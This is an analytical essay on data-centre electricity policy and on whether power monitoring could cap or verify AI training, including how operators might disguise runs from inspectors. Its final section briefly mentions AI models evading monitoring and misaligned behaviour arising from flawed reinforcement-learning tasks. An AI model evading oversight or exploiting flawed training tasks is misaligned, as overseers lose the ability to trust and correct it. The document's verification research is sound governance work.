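Ireland's electricity demand has grown by 24% since 2015, according to Mondaq's *CRU sets out revised grid connection pathway for data centres*, and data centres, most of them around Dublin, are a major cause. In November 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. They had to consider whether the site was in a constrained part of the grid, had its own generation and could cut its demand on request. The regulator said a moratorium would be inappropriate and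 contrary to government policy. But the law firm William Fry's briefing *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* concludes that the criteria were onerous enough to amount to one.

A new policy replaced that direction in December 2025. For data centres with a connection above 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts), DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists two main conditions besides location:

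- The operator must be able to provide new generation, on the site or nearby, that it can turn on when needed.
- New renewable generation must cover at least 80% of the data centre's annual demand.

*New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (Irish Times, 2025) reports that new data centres will have to supply power to homes and businesses too.

The renewable condition is demanding. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts on average would need renewable sources that produce 80 megawatts on average. Onshore wind farms produce perhaps 30% of their rated output over a year, so the operator would need about 270 megawatts of wind capacity. AI companies can probably afford this more easily than other data-centre operators, because electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of running an AI chip.

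CRU's *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025) allows Irish data centres to start growing again if they bring their own generation. The regulator's stated aims were to protect security of supply, work within the limits of the network and help meet the country's renewable and carbon targets. It is too early to know how many operators will accept the policy's terms.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

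The EU's rules have mostly required reporting. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report figures such as total energy use, PUE and water consumption to a European database. The requirement is part of climate policy and does not limit any site's energy use.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to models rather than buildings. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the act calls systemic risk. The act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, using computation rather than energy as the measure of a model's likely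 capability.

A company that doesn't know a model's energy consumption may estimate it from the computing used, so two companies could report very different figures for similar runs. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s, the chip's rated figures give about 20 gigawatt-hours, while measured server power and a realistic utilisation give about 90. Neither of the EU's duties seems likely to have changed how much capacity companies build.

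### China's standard for chips

China also began with buildings. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* describes a three-year plan from 2021 for efficient new data centres, with measures to improve their PUE. Uptime Institute (2025), a data-centre research organisation, compares the Chinese measures to the EU's directive but notes that central control of the economy lets the government push them further. The government wants to close older sites and move their work to more efficient ones.

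In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, was advising companies to use chips that met strict efficiency requirements in new or expanded data centres. NVIDIA's H20, which was designed to comply with American export controls, did not meet the efficiency requirements, according to Harici's *Beijing's energy rules threaten Nvidia H20 chip sales in China*.

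The H20's specifications help explain why. It performs 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second at 400 watts, or 2.7 picojoules per operation, almost four times the H100's 0.7. To satisfy the export rules, NVIDIA cut the chip's arithmetic speed but kept its fast memory, which delivers slightly more data per second than an H100's. Generating tokens depends mostly on memory, so the H20 is much better at it than you would expect from its energy per operation.

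The standard had little immediate effect. Quartz reported that the agency had advised companies such as Alibaba and Tencent not to buy the H20, but that officials were not strictly enforcing the rules, so sales had not suffered. Orders had risen after DeepSeek released its R1 model. NVIDIA had reportedly adjusted the chip to comply and was seeking a meeting with the head of the agency. NVIDIA earned $17.1 billion from China and Hong Kong that fiscal year, about 13% of its total revenue.

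Later measures discouraged foreign chips more openly. In August 2025 Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Reuters then reported that China would require state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*, which summarises the report, says data-centre projects had received $100 billion in state funding since 2021.

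In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres with domestic chips. Wccftech's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the 'Terrible' Power Efficiency* (2025) attributes the cuts to the chips' energy efficiency, which it puts at 30–50% below that of Nvidia's H20. If "50% less efficient" means half as much work per joule, a chip needs twice the energy for the same job, and a half-price tariff exactly offsets the cost of the extra electricity.

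China discouraged the H20 for using too much energy and then subsidised chips that use more. The two policies may conflict less than they seem to, because they could rest on different measures of efficiency. Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses 1.87 picojoules per rated operation, including everything around the chips, which is less than the H20 chip alone. Such a system could pass an efficiency test based on peak arithmetic and still need more electricity than H20s to produce the same output. But the order of events fits industrial policy better than energy saving, since a government trying mainly to save electricity would not make it cheaper for the least efficient users.

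The subsidy probably has a modest effect on how much AI computing China builds. If electricity is about a tenth of operators' costs, halving its price lowers their total costs by about 5%. The subsidy also doesn't help operators get enough chips, which is their main problem.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Customers are requesting far more power from the Texas grid than they are likely to use. In October 2025 the queue to connect large loads to the state's main grid held 205 gigawatts, up from 56 a year earlier, and data centres made up 70% of it, according to Sidley's *How New Law Transforms Large Load Power Projects in Texas* (2025). That share, about 144 gigawatts, is more than four times the roughly 32 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States, so developers will presumably never build most of these projects. Utilities might still build lines for them and charge other customers for the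 cost.

Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to customers with a demand of 75 megawatts or more. Three of its provisions matter most for data centres:

- Large customers must contribute to the cost of connecting them, under uniform standards that the state's utility commission has to write.
- Large loads that connect after 2025 must let the grid operator cut them off during an emergency.
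- A data centre that wants to share a connection with an existing power plant needs approval, because the arrangement can take the plant's output away from other customers.

The commission decided its first case on a shared connection in July 2026 and approved the connection. But according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), the order establishes that emergency cuts can exceed the capacity of the neighbouring plant. For example, the grid operator can order a 500-megawatt data centre beside a 200-megawatt plant to cut more than 200 megawatts.

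The law aims at reliability and fair costs, and McGuireWoods notes that the new connection standards must also support business development in Texas. The law could well increase the number of data centres on the grid, because utilities have more reason to accept customers they can switch off. The study that found room for 76 gigawatts of data centres nationwide assumed that they would cut their use for short periods. It is too early to tell whether the law is bringing more data centres onto the grid.

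### The federal proceeding on large loads

The US federal government has been trying to get data centres connected faster. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider common rules for connecting large loads to the interstate grid, which doesn't include most of Texas.

FERC started with individual grid operators. Its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) lists a December 2025 order to PJM, the country's largest operator, and the January 2026 approval of a new scheme for very large loads in the central states. The PJM order covers co-located loads, which are data centres connected on a power plant's side of the grid connection. PJM must write rules that recognise that these customers can limit how much power they take from the transmission system. A data centre with its own plant can then ask for a smaller connection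 than its full demand would require, which makes on-site generation more attractive.

On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the grid operators to show that their rules for large loads were fair or to propose better ones. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) explains that this approach avoids a single national tariff and leaves less room for lawsuits than a formal rule would. FERC wants to make connections easier while protecting reliability and other customers' bills. If the reforms work, they will ease the limit that electricity supply places on AI.

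### Local moratoria and the lawsuits against them

Opposition has been strongest where companies want to build. In July 2025, DeKalb County, Georgia, paused data-centre development for 100 days after a proposal for a campus of about 95 acres. The county cited diesel fumes, water use, stormwater, noise and possible increases in electricity rates in its resolution. By April 2026, at least 24 places in Georgia and 34 in Michigan had adopted pauses, according to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026).

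Bommarito identified 222 local moratoria in 30 states on data centres, solar and wind farms, and battery storage. Most were on data centres. Local governments adopted 59 in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. Other counts are lower. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that the National League of Cities found at least 76 local attempts to pause or ban data centres, most of them successful. S&P Global reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center counted 54 in July. Bommarito's figure is probably the most complete, because it comes from a search of about 4,400 documents.

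American courts usually defer to local governments on land use, and a moratorium with a legitimate planning purpose will normally survive a legal challenge. But many are badly drafted. Of the 348 texts that Bommarito analysed, 59% didn't define what they were banning and 77% had no exemptions. Some states don't allow moratoriums at all. Loudoun County in Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the world, decided that it had no power to impose a blanket moratorium and began to require special approval for each project instead.

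Developers and officials have overturned several moratoria:

- Hill County, Texas, dropped a one-year pause in June 2026 after a developer sued it for $100 million, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Texas County Rescinds Data Center Moratorium After $100M Lawsuit* (2026). Rivas Valenzuela (2026), in *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*, reports that the county now asks large projects for more information instead.
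- In Logan County, Illinois, the state's attorney declared a 12-month pause invalid, which reopened the way for a $5 billion project (Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*).
- A court in Imperial County, California, found in September 2026 that the county had too little evidence of an immediate threat to justify an emergency moratorium (Dodd (2026), in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*).

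A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a data-centre moratorium, partly because the developer had described its property interest inconsistently, but left it free to sue again, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*.

Bommarito cites an estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects by early 2025. If that figure includes the chips, it represents about 1.3 gigawatts at Jensen Huang's $50 billion per gigawatt. If it covers only buildings and power, it represents about 5 gigawatts at the roughly $12 billion per gigawatt implied by the estimate for a 5-gigawatt site. Either would be a noticeable loss for a country that adds around 10 gigawatts of AI capacity a year. But some of these projects were only delayed, and a company that one county turns away can often build in another.

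### Maine and New York

In April 2026 Maine's legislature became the first in the US to pass a statewide moratorium on large data centres. The bill would have barred state agencies and towns from approving data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, while a council studied their effect on the grid (JURIST, *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US*, 2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*, the bill would have stopped a project in the town of Jay, and a senior legislator complained that the veto put all electricity customers at risk to protect that project. By July at least 15 states had considered similar bills.

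In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an executive order that pauses certain state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more until the state finishes a review of their environmental effects. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that the order doesn't affect local permits or applications that the state had already judged complete. The order also exempts research facilities, including Empire AI, the state's own AI computing project, which suggests that its aim isn't to slow AI down. It focuses on the grid, water, pollution and bills. State agencies must consider making data centres pay for grid upgrades in advance, cut their demand at busy times and contribute to an insurance pool.

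New York had four very large data centres in operation and 39 applications pending, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. In May 2026, nearly 12 gigawatts of data-centre demand was waiting to connect to the state's grid, more than 8 of which had joined the queue in 2025. As in Texas, much of that would probably never have been built. In a separate proceeding, the state has until 12 February 2027 to publish a proposal on connecting large loads, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

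The legislature had passed a broader bill in June, with some obligations starting at 1 megawatt. The bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision in early September, according to Hughes (2026), *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*.

### The bill in Congress

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. Its stated purpose is to stop data-centre construction until a law "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". The bill's findings quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and they mention calls for a ban on superintelligence. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June.

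The bill would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, whatever its size. It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts that can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack or that uses liquid cooling. Two H100 servers, rated at 10.2 kilowatts each, exceed the rack threshold. Meta needed 27 megawatts to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the 20-megawatt site threshold.

All building and upgrading would have to stop at these sites, including those already under construction. The ban on upgrades matters because an operator could otherwise get much more computing from the same electricity supply by replacing old chips.

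Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws that expressly end the moratorium, require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and protect electricity bills, the climate and local communities. Reducing AI risk is therefore one of several aims, and most of the conditions for new data centres resemble those that states and counties have set.

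The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, to discourage companies from avoiding the national pause by building abroad. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre, including its energy use, and could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to check the information.

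## Could electricity be used to limit or verify AI development?

Electricity is better suited to checking what AI companies do than to limiting it. Outsiders can already find many of the largest AI sites and estimate their power, and a fast meter on a site's supply could probably reveal most large training runs there. But a cap on megawatts would still let computing grow as chips became more efficient. A developer with the newest chips could now do 10²⁶ operations in 100 days on less than 10 megawatts.

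### Four properties of chips, applied to electricity

Most proposals to govern AI through its inputs focus on chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people because it is detectable, excludable (its owner can keep others from using it), quantifiable, and made by very few suppliers. The paper rates algorithms low on the first two properties. Chips can't run without electricity, which raises the question of whether electricity has the same properties.

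Large AI sites are easy to detect partly because they use so much electricity. Computers that train leading models need large buildings, cooling equipment and high-capacity grid connections. But smelters and ordinary data centres can use as much power, so high electricity use can identify sites to investigate but can't confirm that they are used for AI.

**Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. A utility can also disconnect a customer, and Texas already requires large new loads to accept power cuts in emergencies. But a company cut off from the grid can generate its own power with gas or solar panels, whereas it can't make its own advanced chips.

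**Quantifiability.** Meters measure electricity very accurately, but the amount of computing a megawatt supports depends on the chips and the number format they use. The table assumes 1,500 watts of supply per H100, 3,900 per Rubin and 35% utilisation.

| Chip and format | Operations in 100 days on 100 MW | Power needed for 10²⁶ operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 50 MW |
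| H100, 8-bit | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 25 MW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 32 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 7 MW |

The same electricity use could therefore support amounts of computing that differ by a factor of nearly seven. An inspector could narrow the range by finding out which chips a site has, but with that much access, the inspector could count the chips instead.

Electricity supply is less concentrated than the supply of AI chips. Sastry and colleagues report that NVIDIA designs over 90% of data-centre GPUs, that TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and that only ASML makes the machines that print them. Electricity comes from thousands of power stations that run on many fuels. The closest thing to a bottleneck is large gas turbines, most of which are made by a few companies, but buyers can switch to smaller turbines or solar panels.

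Electricity is therefore about as easy to detect as chips, but it is harder to withhold, is a worse measure of computing, and comes from far more suppliers.

### How outsiders find AI data centres

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute recognises the sites in its database. Researchers look for three features in satellite images: cooling units outside the buildings or on their roofs, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Repeated images show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. Thermal images from drones help show whether a site is running.

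The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of power, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and their model put the total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, that is

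144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling tons

48,160 × 4.396 kilowatts = 212 megawatts

The method works less well when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Six pieces of evidence gave estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts for each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene.

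The database covers a little under half of the world's AI computing capacity. Many of the missing sites are probably below 100 megawatts or outside the United States. Amazon's standard buildings are hard to measure even when analysts find them, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

This record covers companies that aren't hiding their data centres, and much of it comes from permits and press releases, which a government breaking a treaty would not publish. Other researchers would also have trouble repeating the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own model privately. Images also don't show who is using the chips, and contracts between AI developers and data centre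 owners are often secret.

### How a hidden site might run

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that inspectors could look for hidden sites by monitoring power grids and off-grid generation. It estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which a grid operator would notice. But it notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state could power a secret site without using the grid. With Rubin chips, 130 megawatts would support about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 16 bits, roughly the number xAI used for Grok 3, and over four times as many at 8 bits.

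Such a site would still have to get rid of 130 megawatts of heat. An operator could put the building underground, but the heat would have to go into the air or a body of water, where an infrared camera might detect it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining infrared and ordinary images with inspections of suspect sites and records from data centre suppliers. These records are useful because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. It also suggests checking building designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants.

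Smaller sites are much easier to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations on Rubins at 8 bits needs about 7 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so the run would fit in a building too small to be included in that count, or in part of a declared data centre that does ordinary work. If efficiency grew by 40% a year, the power needed would fall to about 1.4 megawatts in five years. If efficiency stalled, the smallest site that could do a given run would stop shrinking, which would help inspectors.

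### Telling training from inference

At known sites, inspectors could compare the electricity used with what the operator reports. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes this kind of energy monitoring among 12 methods. If an operator declares that a site only answers users' requests and draws 60 megawatts on average, a metered average of 90 would give inspectors a reason to ask questions. But the operator could replace some of that work with training and still draw 60, so the total alone wouldn't reveal the training.

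How a data centre's power use varies over a day gives a weak clue to whether it is training models or running inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, describes training as a steady load that keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days or months. The load from inference varies with the number and difficulty of requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which power use peaked at about 97% of the rated power during training and about 79% during inference. An operator could make inference look more like training by running less urgent inference jobs in quiet hours.

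Training and inference are easier to tell apart by how power draw varies over a few seconds. In each training step, the chips first calculate and then exchange results, and they draw less power during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no steady rhythm, because requests join and leave the batch at every step.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a single meter outside a site could detect this cycle in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They simulated five-minute recordings of a site where one job, either training or inference, used 90% of the computing power and smaller jobs used the rest. The cycle's frequency drifts in a real training run because every step waits for the slowest chip, so they used a method from sonar that tracks a changing frequency. It detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them,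 with false alarms in 1% of recordings.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second would smooth out a cycle that repeats every second. Billing meters commonly record every 15 minutes, so inspectors would need to install their own, but Kimpson and colleagues think a modest meter would be enough.

They also tried eight ways of hiding a run. Varying the amount of work in each step easily defeated simpler tests that look for a fixed frequency. Their own method often missed training only when this variation was extreme, and then it missed up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, extreme variation also meant that the operator needed 93–267% more computing to reach the same result, so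 a hidden run equivalent to 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 2 to 4 × 10²⁶.

The false-alarm rates matter because inspectors would watch many honest sites. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% rate per period would produce about three false alarms a day at each site. At the daily rate of 0.1%, 500 sites would together produce one false alarm every two days, few enough for inspectors to follow up.

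All of these results come from simulated power data. Other work that alternates between calculating and communicating, such as large scientific simulations, could also trigger the test. Batteries between the chips and the meter might smooth out the power swings, and operators have a legitimate reason to install them because the swings strain the grid. Reinforcement learning would probably also be harder to recognise, since the model spends much of its time on inference, generating attempts at tasks.

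Measurements closer to the chip are more precise. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models their classifier had not seen. Training is recognizable mainly by a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights, which occurs because memory speed limits the update.

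Attempts to disguise training as inference slowed the training by 28–69%. The most successful disguise updated only a small set of added weights and mixed these updates with decoy inference. A classifier trained on the other disguises detected it 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time with an extra rule that looked for the dip. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single chip running models of at most 21 billion weights.

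An inspector could avoid attaching probes by reading the power counters built into the chips, but the operator controls the software that reports those readings and could replay old ones. The signals that probes measure can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered a network's design and weights from physical signals. Companies may therefore accept a slow meter at the edge of the site more readily than a fast probe on every chip.

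### Capping megawatts or capping operations

A cap on operations limits the size of each training run. The EU's AI Act also counts operations, but crossing its 10²⁵ threshold only triggers duties for the developer. A cap on megawatts limits the rate of all computing at a site, including experiments and inference. A developer under a power cap could still do a larger run by training for longer, and one under an operations cap could do any number of runs just below the limit.

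The table describes a site that may use at most 100 megawatts for five years and replaces its chips as better ones arrive. The middle column shows how much its computing rate grows. The last two columns multiply that growth by algorithmic progress, first at the threefold yearly rate EPRI cites and then at a slower rate, in case a shortage of computing for experiments holds researchers back.

| Efficiency growth per year | Growth in computing after five years | With algorithms improving 3× a year | With algorithms improving 1.5× a year |
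|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.4× | 1,300× | 41× |
| 20% | 2.5× | 600× | 19× |
| None | 1× | 243× | 7.6× |

If chip efficiency stopped improving, the power cap would hold computing constant, much as a cap on operations holds the size of a run constant. If efficiency instead grew 40% a year, the same cap would allow 5.4 times as much computing after five years. Power would therefore be a steadier proxy for computing if efficiency stalled.

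Under a cap on electricity, computing capacity can still grow as chips become more efficient. A site that replaced its H100s with Rubins on the same power supply would have increased its 8-bit computing capacity by about 36% a year over four years. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8 bits, so the plateau in 16-bit efficiency would have done little to make the cap more effective.

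A regulator could offset efficiency gains by lowering the power cap each year. If efficiency grew 40% a year, holding computing steady would require the cap to fall 29% a year, from 100 megawatts to about 19 after five years. Operators would have to keep buying new chips or switch machines off. If efficiency unexpectedly stayed flat over those five years, the same schedule would cut computing by 81%, so regulators would have to adjust the cap to match the chips on sale. Sastry and colleagues similarly recommend that governments periodically revisit which computing technologies they control.

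Algorithmic progress weakens both caps, and if it continues at 3× a year, it will weaken them far more than chip efficiency does. Recent evidence suggests that this is already a problem for limits on single runs. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Grok 3 took about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, so a cap of 10²⁶ would have stopped it but allowed most of the stronger models that followed.

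Most research computing goes to experiments instead of final training runs. A cap on a company's total power therefore has an advantage over a cap on the size of runs, because it would also restrict experiments and might slow algorithmic progress. Anthropic noted in its disclosure that computing may still be the most important resource for AI research.

### Objections to a power cap

Companies could get around a limit on grid connections by generating their own electricity, so the cap would have to cover all the power a site uses. Gas turbines are visible in satellite images and normally need air-quality permits. But xAI ran some of its turbines before it had permits, so regulators could not rely on permit records alone.

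Companies could also avoid a cap by building elsewhere. Singapore's pause probably sent some projects to Johor, and China has plenty of electricity. The best reply is that companies would still need chips, and countries that control the supply could refuse to ship them to places without a cap, as the Sanders bill proposes. The limit on AI development would then depend mostly on the chip restriction, which would be weaker against China because it makes some of its own chips.

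A cap could also restrict other users of electricity. Sastry and colleagues note that most data centres also host work unrelated to AI, such as ordinary cloud computing. To avoid this, a rule could apply only to halls with dense, liquid-cooled racks, or require separate meters for AI equipment. Households and factories could benefit from the power that AI companies didn't use, but they might also have to pay for lines a utility had already built for those companies.

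A power cap would not limit small models. Sastry and colleagues warn that narrow models trained with little computing could have dangerous capabilities, and that people can run copies of a finished model on modest hardware. They would still exempt small-scale computing from controls, to protect privacy and keep the rules practical. A cap could therefore address only the risks of large-scale training or use, and governments would need other rules for the rest.

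Developers could also split a training run among sites that are each below the limit, such as ten 100-megawatt sites for a one-gigawatt run. Baker and colleagues say that training spread across many small clusters is harder to verify. A cap on each company's total power would in principle prevent this, but inspectors would have to know who rents which chips. Power use at sites training one model in step would rise and fall together, which might help inspectors connect them.

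Finally, a cap could harm people who live near the sites. If the rules counted only grid power, companies would build more generators on site, and neighbours would breathe the exhaust, as they did near xAI's turbines in Memphis. A town might also lose tax revenue if a cap stopped a project. Limits on pollution and fair charges for grid upgrades would protect residents more directly, and governments can adopt both without capping AI.

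### Limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on models instead of inputs. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model has a lower perplexity when it assigns a higher probability to each word that comes next. The logarithm of perplexity is the training loss that appears in scaling laws. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, a model at 0.69 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

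Developers would agree not to pass a given score until they had met a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed such limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they argue shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

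A limit based on perplexity would catch much of the progress that caps on inputs such as electricity miss. If a better algorithm produces a stronger model from the same electricity, the model's perplexity score improves and it reaches the limit sooner. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who, for this reason, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing AI development than compute alone.

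Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming the data but listing three drawbacks. The first is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability, as 凤凰网 reports. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

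Companies could also game the score by changing their training so that loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has found evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights a related point from the reply, that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train.

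Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress reinforcement learning would still allow under a perplexity cap. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall, with a range of 35–75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

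Perplexity also depends on how a company splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this problem.

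Alongside perplexity, Kaplan would track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures reflect the actual risks more closely than megawatts or operations do, but they are harder to check from outside. An inspector can read a power meter without trusting the company, but can score a model only as reliably as the company's access allows, and can't score an undeclared model. Power monitoring could support a capability limit by exposing large undeclared training runs, though it would be weakest against reinforcement learning, where a limit on perplexity is also weakest.
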